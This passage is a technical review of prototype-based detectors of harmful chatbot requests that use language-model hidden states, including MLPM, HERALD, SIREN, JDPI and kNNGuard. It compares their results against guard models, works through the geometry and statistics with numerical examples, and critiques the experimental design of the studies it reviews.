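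No weighting of the layers can correct a mistake that occurs in the same way at every layer. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that MLPM misclassified some WildGuardMix requests with all four of their main models, including 24% of the requests about social stereotypes and discrimination, 19% of those with sexual content and 17% of those about fraud and illegal activities, but none about cyberattacks or violence. When MLPM makes the same mistake with four separately trained models, using another layer of one of them is unlikely to fix it.

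Some of these cases may be labelling problems. One request labelled harmful asks for a guideline on how a robot babysitter should talk to a 15-year-old about sex and consent, which many safety policies would permit.

### Fitting the weights on the prototypes' own examples

Chrabąszcz and colleagues fit the layer weights on the entire training set, which they also use to compute the means and covariances. Each example pulls its class mean towards itself, so the layers look more accurate on these examples than they are on new requests.

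A layer that contains no information about harm shows how large the effect can be. Its two class means still differ slightly by chance. If its hidden states vary independently in 4,096 directions, the covariance is known and the two classes are equally large, the squared Mahalanobis distance between the means of $n$ examples averages about 4 × 4,096/$n$. That gives the following results:

| Training examples | AUROC on those examples | AUROC on new requests |
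|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The problem is probably smaller in MLPM, because real hidden states vary mostly in fewer directions and shrinkage reduces the effect further. The inflation also affects all layers, and with plenty of examples the informative layers are still easy to distinguish. But with 100 examples, every layer may separate the training data almost perfectly, which leaves the regression little basis for choosing between them. This may be another reason why MLPM's lead over logistic regression was smallest with 100 examples.

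A developer can avoid the problem with cross-validation, scoring each fifth of the examples with prototypes computed from the other four fifths, so that no example influences the prototypes that score it. The developer fits the weights on the resulting layer probabilities, then recomputes the prototypes from all the data. This needs no further passes through the language model because the hidden states are already saved.

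### The gain over a single layer

Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested the effect of using multiple layers by comparing the full MLPM with a version that uses only the last layer. The table gives average F1 over the eight test sets.

| Model | Euclidean, several layers | Mahalanobis, last layer | Mahalanobis, several layers | Gain over last layer (Mahalanobis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 83.73 | 86.25 | 88.30 | 2.05 |
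| Mistral | 80.38 | 84.18 | 87.55 | 3.37 |
| OLMo2 | 85.74 | 89.44 | 90.18 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 | 78.96 | 85.36 | 85.95 | 0.59 |

Using several layers helps more with Euclidean distance, adding 2.1 to 6.6 points. But for every model, Euclidean distance with several layers still scores lower than Mahalanobis distance with one, so a developer who can make only one of these improvements gains more by estimating the covariance.

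With Mahalanobis distance, combining several layers gives a higher F1 than using the last layer alone in 28 of the 32 combinations of model and test set. Part of the gain may come from the threshold for flagging a request, since the last-layer version uses GDA's even-odds threshold, while the regression that combines the layers can adjust its threshold to the training data. Qwen3's F1 rises by 4.0 points on WildJailbreak, where most requests are harmful, and falls by 3.1 on ToxicChat, where most are benign, as would happen if the detector simply flagged more requests. Mistral's F1 rises by 4.6 points on WildJailbreak and 9.4 on ToxicChat, which a change of threshold alone is unlikely to explain.

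The comparison also favours MLPM because the last layer is not always the best. In Mohammad and Bayazıt's tests of HERALD, the best single layer beat the last one by 0.6 to 0.8 points. If the same differences apply to MLPM, its advantage over a well-chosen layer would be about 1.3 points with Llama, 2.8 with Mistral and close to zero with OLMo2. These estimates are rough because the two detectors process the hidden states differently.

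Chrabąszcz and colleagues varied the strength of the L1 penalty and plotted average F1 against the fraction of layers that remained. A sparse subset consistently did better than a single layer or all layers. This fits the correlation argument, because most of the benefit comes from a few layers and the others mainly add weights to estimate. The plot averages F1 over the test sets, though, so a developer should choose the penalty on separate validation data.

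### MLPM against guard models

MLPM's strongest result is with OLMo2, where it has a higher average F1 than any guard model in the comparison.

| Detector | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| MLPM with OLMo2, 7 billion parameters | 90.18 |
| WildGuard | 88.93 |
| MLPM with Llama, 8 billion | 88.30 |
| MLPM with Mistral, 7 billion | 87.55 |
| MLPM with Qwen3, 8 billion | 85.95 |
| Granite Guardian | 85.62 |
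| Llama Guard 3 | 79.56 |
| Aegis-Guard-D | 78.82 |
| ShieldGemma | 73.10 |

WildGuard is the most informative comparison because its developers trained it on WildGuardMix, which they also created, so it and MLPM learned from similar labels. MLPM beats WildGuard with only one of the four models, by 1.25 points. About two thirds of that lead comes from ToxicChat, where MLPM scores 76.5% and WildGuard 70.1%. WildGuard is slightly ahead on Aegis and HarmBench. MLPM therefore seems to perform about as well as the best guard here, with a tiny fraction of the compute. Its large leads over Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are less informative because those guards use different definitions of harm.

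A larger model does not always make a better detector. With Qwen3, average F1 rises from 78.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 87.1% at 32 billion. With OLMo2, it is 90.2% at 7 billion, 89.8% at 13 billion and 90.2% at 32 billion. Training also seems to matter. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues applied MLPM to versions of OLMo2 saved during training, average F1 rose from 54% to 72% early in pretraining and by only 6 more points during the rest of it. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations, then added 10 points.

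MLPM also works on models that replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which carry information forward in a running summary of the text. On three such Nemotron models, it averaged 87.5% to 88.3%. It beat the better of two single-layer baselines by 1.1 and 1.6 points on two of the models and matched it on the third.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested how much safer a chatbot becomes when it refuses every request that MLPM flags, which F1 does not measure. They used the WildGuardMix test set, with WildGuard judging the responses.

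| Model | Harmful requests that succeed, without MLPM | With MLPM | Benign requests refused, without MLPM | With MLPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 36.2% | 15.5% | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| Mistral | 78.3% | 15.9% | 1.9% | 6.2% |
| OLMo2 | 20.8% | 14.6% | 5.9% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3 | 50.5% | 18.3% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

MLPM helps most with Mistral, which refuses few harmful requests by itself. OLMo2 gives the highest F1, but MLPM adds much less to it because OLMo2 already refuses many of the requests that MLPM would catch. In every case, about one harmful request in six still succeeds.

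### False alarms

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also ran MLPM on seven datasets without harmful requests, including school mathematics, programming tasks, exam questions and general instructions. It flagged 0.8% of requests with Llama and OLMo2 and 1.1% with Mistral, averaged over the datasets.

With Llama, all the false alarms came from two datasets. MLPM flagged about 31 of 805 instructions (3.9%) in Alpaca and about 14 of 790 questions (1.8%) in TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. It flagged none of the 5,387 requests in the other five datasets, which include the mathematics, code and exam questions. Alpaca resembles everyday chatbot use more closely than school mathematics does, so 3.9% is a better guide than the 0.8% average to what the operator of a general assistant should expect. With OLMo2, the false alarm rate on Alpaca is lower, at 1.5%.

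Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, are much less suitable. With the base version of Llama, MLPM flagged 7.0% of the harmless requests, and 14% of those in Alpaca.

### Computational cost

At each layer it uses, MLPM multiplies the hidden state by one stored vector per class. For $\hat N$ layers, $d$ numbers per hidden state and two classes, this takes about $4\hat N d$ operations, or roughly 524,000 with all 32 layers of the Llama model. Chrabąszcz and colleagues estimate the number of operations in prefill from the model's large matrix multiplications, and their formula gives about 350 billion for a 20-token request. MLPM therefore adds about 0.00015% to the operations in prefill. The share is smaller for longer requests, because prefill takes more operations with every token while MLPM uses only the last token's hidden states.

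Dropping layers from the detector saves little computation, since the detector's total is negligible, but it could save time by letting an operator stop flagged requests early. If the highest remaining layer is layer 20, the operator can stop a flagged request there without running the last 12 layers. A detector that relies on the final layers, as MLPM does with OLMo2, needs the full prefill.

### Other ways to combine layers

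HERALD and SIREN also use many layers, but they pass different information to the final classifier.

| Detector | What it takes from each layer | How it combines layers | Best average F1 | Source of training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPM | A harm probability | Weighted sum | 90.2 on eight test sets | WildGuardMix |
| HERALD | The hidden state's alignment with a harm direction | Seven features of the sequence, then a small neural network | 89.3 on eight test sets | WildGuardMix |
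| SIREN | Selected entries of the average hidden state | A neural network on all selected entries | 86.7 on seven test sets | The training portions of the same seven datasets |

HERALD classifies a request by its projections $p_1,\dots,p_L$ onto the harm directions of successive layers. Mohammad and Bayazıt reduce this sequence to seven features: the final projection, the mean, the total rise, the curvature, the monotonicity, the onset layer and the projection at the onset layer. Curvature is the average absolute value of $p_{l+1}-2p_l+p_{l-1}$, so a sequence that zigzags has high curvature. Monotonicity is the share of steps between layers where the projection increases. The onset layer is the first where the projection exceeds the 90th percentile of the projections in training.

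The following two invented requests have the same projection at the last layer, so a classifier that uses only that layer could not distinguish them. The onset threshold in this example is 0.25.

| Feature | Steady request: 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.35, 0.4 | Erratic request: 0.2, 0, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Final projection | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Total rise | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Curvature | 0.05 | 0.5 |
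| Monotonicity | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Onset layer | 4 | 3 |
| Projection at onset | 0.35 | 0.3 |

A neural network with 288 parameters then classifies the seven features. HERALD's curvature, monotonicity and onset features depend on the order of the layers, whereas MLPM's weighted sum would give the same results if the layers were shuffled consistently in training and testing.

Using all seven features instead of only the final projection raises average F1 by 1.6 points with Llama, 1.9 with Mistral and 1.5 with OLMo2. The gains over the best single layer are 0.8, 1.3 and 0.8 points, respectively. With OLMo2, the gain over the best single layer is largest on WildJailbreak (1.9 points) and smallest on SimpleSafetyTests (0.2 points), whose harmful requests are direct.

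Mohammad and Bayazıt also gave the full sequence of projections to networks that had to learn their own features. With Llama, a small network of the same size averaged 85.2%, compared with 85.5% for the best single layer. A recurrent network, which reads the layers in order, reached 85.7%, and HERALD's hand-designed features reached 86.3%. The benefit of using every layer therefore depended on how the classifier summarised them, although differences of half a point are small.

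HERALD and MLPM can be compared directly because they use the same four models, training data and eight test sets. With every model, MLPM has the higher average, by 0.9 to 2.0 points, but HERALD scores higher on WildJailbreak, by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Both raise few false alarms, though HERALD flags slightly more harmless requests (1.1% with OLMo2, against 0.8% for MLPM). Neither team ran the other's detector, so differences in data preparation could account for gaps of this size.

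The two teams may also have used different scores. Mohammad and Bayazıt say they report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and benign classes. HarmBench has no benign requests, so a single missed prompt would make the benign F1 zero and keep macro F1 below 50%. HERALD's reported 97.4% with OLMo2 must therefore be ordinary F1, at least on that set.

HERALD's comparison with guard models is harder to trust. The main results label the guards A to D, and an appendix identifies guard D, which scored 96.4% on WildJailbreak, as Llama Guard 3. But Chrabąszcz and colleagues measured 67.8% for Llama Guard 3 on the same test set. Their scores for Llama Guard 3 are within two points of guard A's on all eight test sets, though the appendix identifies guard A as an Aegis model. The names are probably mixed up. Until this is resolved, HERALD's 1.5-point lead over the best guard on WildJailbreak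 is weak evidence that it beats any particular product. The lead also shrinks to 0.9 points on 412 prompts that Mohammad and Bayazıt chose for sharing little wording and no attack strategy with the training data.

*LLM Safety From Within* introduced SIREN, which selects individual entries of the hidden states before combining layers. SIREN averages the hidden states over all tokens and trains a linear probe with an L1 penalty at each layer. It then ranks the entries by the size of their weights and keeps the smallest set whose share of the total exceeds a chosen threshold. If four entries have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% and the threshold is 60%, the first two remain. MLPM instead uses the L1 penalty to remove whole layers.

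SIREN then multiplies the selected entries of layer $l$ by

$$\alpha_l=\frac{f_l-f_{\min}}{f_{\max}-f_{\min}},$$

where $f_l$ is the F1 of that layer's probe on validation data and $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values across layers. The best layer gets a factor of 1 and the worst a factor of 0. If their F1 scores are 85% and 70%, a layer at 80% gets 0.67. A neural network takes the scaled entries from all layers as its input, so it can learn interactions between layers that a weighted sum misses. It also has far more to learn, with 14 million trainable parameters for a model of 4 billion, while MLPM fits at most one weight per layer and an intercept.

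With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, SIREN averages a macro F1 of 86.7%, compared with 83.4% for Qwen3Guard, a guard model fine-tuned from the same base. The shared base makes the comparison fairer, but SIREN learned from the training portions of all seven datasets, so it could pick up each dataset's definition of harm. More than half of its lead comes from the OpenAI moderation set, where it scores 91.2% and Qwen3Guard 78.3%. Qwen3Guard is ahead by 1.4 points on ToxicChat and 2.3 points on WildGuardMix.

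SIREN's average can't be compared with MLPM's because the detectors were trained and tested on different data, and some of SIREN's test sets contain model responses as well as requests. The difference in training data alone could affect the scores more than how the detectors combine layers. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained MLPM on ToxicChat's training examples instead of WildGuardMix, its F1 on ToxicChat with Llama rose from 69.2% to 83.7%, whereas adding more layers had raised it by only 4.4 points.

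## Several prototypes per class and learning a category from few examples

MLPM uses one harmful prototype per layer, no matter how many kinds of harm its examples cover. This works if harmful requests lie broadly on one side of the benign ones. If they form groups on opposite sides, their average falls among the benign requests and resembles no harmful request.

### When one mean fails

Suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers. Three fraud requests lie at (−5, 1), (−4, −1) and (−3, 0), and three self-harm requests lie at (3, 0), (4, 1) and (5, −1). Three benign requests lie between the two groups, at (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 2). The benign mean is (0, 1). The mean of all six harmful requests is (0, 0), the same point as one of the benign requests.

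With these two prototypes and straight-line distance, the classifier labels every request below y = 0.5 harmful. It misses two of the six harmful requests and flags one of the three benign ones. Mahalanobis distance gives the same nine labels. No linear probe can label all nine correctly, because the benign request at (0, 0) lies on the straight line between a fraud request and a self-harm request.

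Two harmful prototypes solve the problem. The fraud mean is (−4, 0) and the self-harm mean is (4, 0), and a request now counts as harmful if the nearest of the three prototypes is a harmful one. In general, the distance to a class with several prototypes is the distance to its nearest one:

$$d_c(h)=\min_k\, d(h,\mu_{c,k}).$$

All nine requests now get the right label. The boundary is two straight lines that meet at a corner, with the benign region between them.

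If the examples are labeled by harm category, a developer can compute one mean per category. Otherwise, the usual method is k-means clustering. The developer chooses a number of clusters and a starting point for each, assigns every example to the nearest point, moves each point to the mean of the examples assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

A hidden state with 4,096 numbers has room for many groups that lie in different directions without being opposite one another. If the benign mean is (0, 0), fraud lies around (4, 0) and self-harm around (0, 4), a single harmful mean at (2, 2) separates the classes well. But the gap between the benign and harmful means shrinks as the number of groups grows. Suppose ten equally large categories each lie four standard deviations from the benign mean, at right angles to one another. With straight-line distance,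 a single harmful mean then catches 74% of harmful requests and flags 26% of benign ones. Ten separate prototypes catch 98% and flag 21%. False alarms remain high because a benign request can be flagged for landing near any of the ten harmful prototypes.

Real hidden states seem closer to the favourable case, because the nonlinear classifiers compared earlier could have drawn a boundary around separate groups but did no better than a single pair of prototypes.

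### From several prototypes to nearest neighbours

A developer can keep splitting classes until every example is its own prototype. The rule then gives a new request the label of the most similar example, which is nearest-neighbour classification. It can follow a boundary of any shape, but it lets every odd or mislabelled example decide the label of the requests closest to it.

Suppose someone adds a benign request at (1, 1) to the nine examples above and labels it harmful by mistake. A new benign request at (0.9, 0.8) is closest to that example, so the nearest-neighbour rule flags it. With cluster means, the mistake only moves the self-harm prototype from (4, 0) to (3.25, 0.25), and the new request is still classified as benign. The k-nearest-neighbour rule reduces the problem by using the majority label among several neighbours. With three neighbours, two are correctly labelled benign examples,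 so the new request is classified as benign.

Averaging also saves memory. A nearest-neighbour classifier with 10,000 examples stores about 82 megabytes per layer of the Llama model, compared with 16 kilobytes for two class means.

### Prototypical networks

Prototypes became popular for learning from few examples through the work of Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*. Their task was to recognise new classes, such as letters from an unfamiliar alphabet, from one to five examples each. The labelled examples of the new classes form the support set, and the items to classify are the queries. The classifier averages each class's support examples into a prototype $c_k$ and compares the query $x$ with all of them:

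$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{\exp\!\left(-\lVert f(x)-c_k\rVert^2\right)}{\sum_j \exp\!\left(-\lVert f(x)-c_j\rVert^2\right)}.$$

Here $f$ is a neural network that turns an image into a vector. If a query's squared distances to three prototypes are 1, 3 and 4, the probability of the first class is 0.84.

Up to this point the method is the nearest-mean rule. The new part is that Snell and colleagues trained $f$ for this exact use, in many small exercises called episodes. Each episode has four steps:

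1. Pick some classes at random from the training data, for example 20.
2. Pick a few support examples from each class, for example 5, and average their vectors into prototypes.
3. Pick other examples of the same classes as queries, for example 15 per class, and compute the probability of each query's correct class.
4. Adjust the network to raise those probabilities.

Because the classes change from one episode to the next, the network has to learn to produce vectors that lie close to their class mean for almost any class, rather than memorise particular classes.

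On miniImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the network trained on 64 classes and then had to tell apart five classes it had never seen. It reached 49% accuracy with one example per class and 68% with five, compared with 20% for guessing. Nearest neighbours on features from an ordinarily trained classifier reached 29% and 50%. With one example per class, the class mean is just that example, so the 20-point gap must come from how the network was trained and from the choice of distance measure.

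### Why the mean is the right summary

For squared straight-line distance, the mean is the point with the smallest total distance to a set of examples. For any candidate point $m$ and examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$ with mean $\bar z$,

$$\sum_i \lVert z_i-m\rVert^2=\sum_i \lVert z_i-\bar z\rVert^2+n\,\lVert \bar z-m\rVert^2.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $m$, and the second is zero only when $m$ is the mean. For the numbers 0, 1 and 5, the total squared distance is 14 from the mean (2) and 17 from the median (1). Without squaring, the median gives the smaller total, 5 compared with 6 for the mean.

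The same holds for every distance in a family called Bregman divergences, which have the form

$$d_\varphi(z,m)=\varphi(z)-\varphi(m)-(z-m)^{\top}\nabla\varphi(m)$$

for some strictly convex function $\varphi$. Setting $\varphi(z)=\lVert z\rVert^2$ gives squared straight-line distance, and $\varphi(z)=z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z$ gives squared Mahalanobis distance, so MLPM's use of class means fits its distance measure. *Prototypical Bregman Networks* adds that no other family of divergences has this property.

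Cosine distance is not in the family. For example, the mean of (10, 0) and (0, 1) is (5, 0.5), which points almost the same way as the first example, but the direction closest to both in angle is halfway between them, along (1, 1). A developer who uses cosine distance should therefore scale all examples to the same length before averaging. Snell and colleagues found that squared straight-line distance worked much better than cosine distance, and suggested that this was because cosine distance is outside the family.

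### Hidden states that no one trained for prototypes

Prototypical networks use one prototype per class, even though images of one class can look very different. This works because training changes the vectors. If a class forms two clusters on either side of another class, the loss is high and training brings the clusters together.

MLPM has no such step, so it leaves the hidden states unchanged whether or not harmful requests cluster around a mean. Estimating the covariance is a limited substitute, since Mahalanobis distance equals straight-line distance after a linear transformation of the hidden states. That transformation can stretch and rotate the space, but it cannot merge two clusters of harmful requests that lie on opposite sides of the benign ones.

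### JDPI and contrastive training

A moderator can instead train the vectors. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) does this in a detector called JDPI (Jailbreak Detection with Prototype Inference). JDPI uses the output of a sentence encoder rather than the intermediate layers of a language model. The encoder is a separate, much smaller network that turns a whole text into one vector. JDPI can therefore screen requests to any chatbot, including one whose hidden states the operator cannot access, but it must run the encoder on each request as an extra step.

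Qiu and Li first fine-tuned the encoder by contrastive training, which uses pairs of texts. Two harmful texts or two benign texts form a positive pair, and one of each forms a negative pair. The loss is

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{p}\sum_{n}\exp\big[\lambda(s_n-s_p)\big]\Big),$$

where $s_p$ and $s_n$ are the cosine similarities of a positive and a negative pair, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly differences count. With $\lambda=20$, a positive pair at 0.3 and a negative pair at 0.6 give a loss of 6. If training moves them to 0.8 and 0.1, the loss falls almost to zero. The encoder thus learns to place harmful texts near one another and away from benign ones, whatever their topics.

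They then ran k-means separately on the harmful and the benign examples, with 4 to 12 clusters per class. A new text's score depends on its cosine distances to the nearest harmful and the nearest benign prototype.

For comparison, they fitted a linear classifier to the output of the same fine-tuned encoder. The table gives accuracy on held-out texts from the dataset used for training. BeaverTailsQA contains questions with answers. TomGibbs contains jailbreaks that use word-substitution ciphers, mixed with harmless conversations.

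| Dataset | JDPI | Linear classifier | JDPI's gain from contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 94.13 | 94.43 | 14.81 |
| WildJailbreak | 95.24 | 95.54 | 16.54 |
| BeaverTailsQA | 80.48 | 82.24 | 9.14 |
| TomGibbs | 89.73 | 95.31 | 17.97 |

The prototype classifier's gains of 9.1 to 18.0 points are the more important result, since the linear classifier gained only 3.8 to 12.6 points from the same training. Prototypes benefit more because a nearest-prototype rule depends on the vectors forming clusters, which this training teaches them to do. A linear classifier can find a useful direction even without neat clusters. After the training, the two rules perform almost equally well on WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. Their accuracy falls when the test data come from a different dataset than the training data.

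On WildGuardMix, JDPI has an F1 of 94.4% and MLPM with Llama has 88.0%, but the two figures come from different tests. Qiu and Li pooled the dataset's published training and test sets and split a sample into new ones, so their test texts probably resemble the training texts more closely.

Qiu and Li stress that JDPI needs fewer labels than the linear classifier, which used 36,000 more examples on three of the datasets. On WildGuardMix, JDPI used 15,846 labelled examples, too many for a few-shot method, and the classifier used 51,846. The saving is partly a result of how they designed the experiment, since they did not report how well the classifier does with only JDPI's examples.

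Qiu and Li also did not report a version with one prototype per class, so their main results do not measure the benefit of having several. There is a hint in a second round of training, where they trained the encoder to pull the harmful clusters apart from one another while keeping them away from benign texts. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when points are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster and near 0 when clusters overlap.

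| WildGuardMix | Silhouette between harmful clusters | Silhouette between harmful and benign | JDPI's AUROC | JDPI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.986 | 94.1% |
| After five further iterations | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.961 | 91.2% |

Sharper harmful clusters made the detector worse, and the same happened on BeaverTailsQA. The score of 0.22 also shows that the harmful class had little internal structure after the first round, so one harmful prototype might have done nearly as well. These clusters came from k-means rather than from human harm categories, but the result is still evidence against treating distinct clusters as a goal, since a detector needs distance between harmful and benign requests.

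### kNNGuard

Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026), in *kNNGuard*, went to the opposite extreme and did not average at all. Their detector compares a request's hidden states with a bank of just 50 safe and 50 unsafe examples. In the standard configuration, which Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, sets out in full, it works as follows:

1. Put a system prompt in front of the request that asks the model to judge whether it is allowed, and save the last token's hidden state at nine evenly spaced layers.
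2. At each layer, subtract the bank's mean from every entry and divide by its standard deviation.
3. Find the 13 bank examples with the smallest cosine distance and let them vote, each with a weight of one divided by its distance.
4. Average the nine votes, giving more weight to layers where the two halves of the bank lie further apart.
5. Combine the result with a second nearest-neighbour score from a small sentence encoder.

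With three neighbours instead of 13, two unsafe examples at distances 0.2 and 0.4 and a safe one at 0.5 would have weights of 5, 2.5 and 2. The score would be 7.5/9.5, or 0.79.

The detector computes its layer weights from a formula instead of a regression. For each layer, it divides the squared gap between the two class means by the spread within the classes to get a ratio $J_l$, then sets the weight in proportion to $\exp(J_l)$. The weights differ only mildly. For example, a layer with a ratio of 0.6 gets about 1.5 times the weight of one with 0.2. Mild weighting is sensible with only 100 examples, because that is little data for learning weights as MLPM does.

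In the last step, the detector measures each score's confidence by its distance from 0.5. If one score's confidence exceeds the other's by more than 0.1, the detector uses that score alone. Otherwise, it blends the two. For example, a hidden-state score of 0.79 (confidence 0.29) would override an encoder score of 0.40 (confidence 0.10).

Abdelfattah and colleagues tested the detector in six domains. In three of them (code instructions, code outputs and medical prompts), the task was to keep an assistant on its topic. The other three were general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Mindgard's *kNNGuard* (2026), a summary by the security company that developed the detector with Lancaster University, reports an average F1 of 87.4%. Two guard models from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 82.7% and 79.2%, but each was run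 only on the tests relevant to it, and Mindgard says the results are not fully comparable.

F1 varied widely by domain. It was 99.1% and 99.3% on the two code domains and 95.3% on medical prompts. If the 87.4% average is a plain mean over six domains, the three security domains averaged only about 77%. Fifty examples per class are enough to tell medical questions from other questions, but harmful and harmless requests on the same topic are much harder to separate.

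kNNGuard took 47 milliseconds per prompt, 2.7 times faster than the quicker Nemotron guard and nearly ten times faster than the other. But the system prompt changes the hidden states, so an operator who uses it cannot take them from the chatbot's ordinary prefill as MLPM does. The system prompt is optional.

Building the bank of 100 examples took about 8 seconds. Mindgard compares this with nearly seven hours for fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning used 13,854 prompts. Building a bank from those same prompts took 6.9 minutes, still about 60 times faster than fine-tuning.

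Ronchetti independently tested the detector on Aegis 2.0, a later version of the Aegis dataset. On prompts of up to 256 tokens, its AUROC was 0.81 with a Qwen model and 0.75 with a Gemma model, which both have about 4 billion parameters. These scores are far below what the best detectors achieve on easier data.

On prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, the hidden-state part fell to 0.59 and 0.52 on the two models, close to chance. All its reference examples were short, and hidden states shift as prompts grow longer, so a long harmless prompt no longer resembles a short harmless one. Using a separate bank of longer examples for long prompts raised the average of the two models from 0.55 to 0.72. Taking hidden states at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised it to 0.83. The same shift should also affect class means computed from short examples, so a small set of examples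 has to match real traffic in length as well as in topic.

### MLPM with 100 and 1,000 examples

Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained MLPM and their baselines on random samples of WildGuardMix. Each cell of the table lists MLPM's F1 first, then the F1 of logistic regression on a single layer.

| Model | 100 examples | 1,000 | 10,000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 82.7 / 81.8 | 86.2 / 84.1 | 87.8 / 84.6 | 88.1 / 86.3 |
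| Mistral | 79.6 / 76.7 | 85.1 / 82.0 | 87.0 / 84.6 | 87.3 / 85.7 |
| OLMo2 | 85.7 / 85.5 | 87.1 / 87.2 | 87.8 / 87.4 | 90.2 / 87.8 |
| Qwen3 | 79.2 / 80.4 | 84.0 / 82.6 | 86.1 / 83.7 | 86.6 / 85.2 |

Logistic regression scores higher than MLPM only with Qwen3 at 100 examples and, by 0.1 points, with OLMo2 at 1,000. XGBoost, the other baseline, scores lower than MLPM at every size.

These are probably scores on WildGuardMix alone, including the baselines' scores with all the data. The exception is MLPM's 90.2 with OLMo2, which is the average over the eight test sets. Its score on WildGuardMix is 88.5. The jump of 2.4 points after 10,000 examples therefore probably comes from mixing up these two scores, and the real gain is about 0.7 points.

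For every model, MLPM with 1,000 examples comes within about 3 points of its result with all the data. Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that MLPM can adapt to new threats with only a few examples. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because a random sample of 100 contains perhaps three or four examples from each of WildGuardMix's harm categories, and the test requests come from the same dataset. An operator who faces a new threat, by contrast, has thousands of examples of old categories and a handful of the new one.

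### Adding a category from 20 examples

Suppose an operator has 10,000 harmful examples with a mean of (6, 0) and a benign prototype at (0, 0). A new kind of scam appears, and staff label 20 examples of it, with a mean of (0, 6). The operator can average these into the existing harmful prototype or give them their own prototype. The table shows how each choice affects a typical new scam request at (0, 6), which is a distance of 6 from the benign prototype.

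| Use of the 20 examples | Harmful prototypes | Distance to the nearest one | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folded in, each example counting equally | (5.99, 0.01) | 8.5 | Benign |
| Folded in, old and new means counting equally | (3, 3) | 4.2 | Harmful |
| Own prototype | (6, 0) and (0, 6) | 0 | Harmful |

Adding 20 examples moves the harmful mean 0.2% of the way towards the mean of the new examples. The operator would need more than 4,100 scam examples before the classifier labelled a typical scam correctly. Giving the old and new means equal weight works here, but it moves the boundary closer to the old categories. If the old examples covered ten categories and all eleven categories had equal weight, scams would have a weight of one eleventh and the classifier would let them through again.

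Adding a separate prototype leaves the old ones where they are. In GDA, it becomes a third class, and the probability of harm is the sum over both harmful prototypes. For a request with squared distances of 4 to the benign prototype, 9 to the old harmful one and 1 to the new one, the probability of harm rises from 0.08 to 0.82. Setting the priors by counting examples would prevent this increase. With 10,000 benign examples, the new prototype's prior would be 500 times smaller than the benign prototype's, and the probability would stay at 0.08.

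The new prototype can use the shared covariance, which is necessary because 20 examples are too few to estimate a separate one. But if hidden states vary by one standard deviation in each of $k$ directions, the mean of 20 examples misses the true mean by a squared distance of about $k/20$. On average, this error adds the same amount to each request's squared distance from the new prototype. The benign prototype is the mean of thousands of examples, so its error adds almost nothing. The table shows the effect for a category whose true mean lies three standard deviations from the benign mean.

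| Directions of variation | Extra squared distance | New requests caught | AUROC against benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 92% | 0.98 |
| 100 | 5 | 70% | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 50 | Under 1% | 0.80 |
| 4,096 | 205 | Almost none | 0.67 |

An operator can correct much of this by subtracting the expected penalty or by setting a separate threshold for the new prototype. The falling AUROC is harder to correct, because it reflects noise in the prototype's direction. Mahalanobis distance makes the problem worse by giving all 4,096 directions equal spread, so a prototype built from few examples needs more shrinkage than the old ones.

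A nearest-neighbour classifier avoids the choice between folding new examples into an existing prototype and giving them their own. With 13 neighbours, the 10,000 old examples have no effect if the 20 scams are closer to the request, and about seven close scams are enough for a majority. With fewer, the outcome depends on the labels of the next closest older examples.

With either method, the detector may learn the topic of the new examples instead of the harm. Suppose the operator decides to forbid gambling advice and builds a prototype at (0, 6) from 20 such requests. A homework question about the odds of a dice game might lie at (1, 4), which is 2.2 from the gambling prototype and 4.1 from the benign one, so the detector flags it. To prevent this, the operator should also collect a similar number of harmless requests on the same topic and give them their own benign prototype.

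## Why a harmful prototype might cover categories it has never seen

An operator can add a prototype for a new kind of harm only after someone has noticed it and labelled some examples. Until then, the existing harmful prototype has to catch it. Chrabąszcz and colleagues suggest that MLPM can do this because it captures general safety signals, but they don't explain why such signals would exist or why a class mean would pick them up. An explanation needs four premises:

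1. Different harm categories differ from benign requests partly in the same way. This common difference is the general harm component, and whatever else sets a category apart is its category residual.
2. Averaging over many categories keeps the general harm component and shrinks the residuals, because the residuals point in different directions.
3. Requests from a new category contain enough of the general harm component to cross the threshold.
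4. Harmless requests on the same topic do not.

If the fourth premise fails, the prototype can catch requests about poisoning someone only by also flagging ordinary questions about medicines.

### A simple model of the argument

The following model is an illustration, and its geometry is much tidier than that of real hidden states. The covariance is the identity, so hidden states vary equally in all directions, and the benign mean is at the origin. There are $K$ training categories of equal size, and category $k$ has the mean $g+q\,r_k$. Here $g$ is the general harm component, with length 1, and $r_k$ is a vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to $g$ and to the other categories' vectors. Each residual therefore has length $q$. The harmful prototype is the average of the category means:

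$$\mu_+=g+\frac{q}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}r_k,\qquad \lVert\mu_+\rVert^2=1+\frac{q^2}{K}.$$

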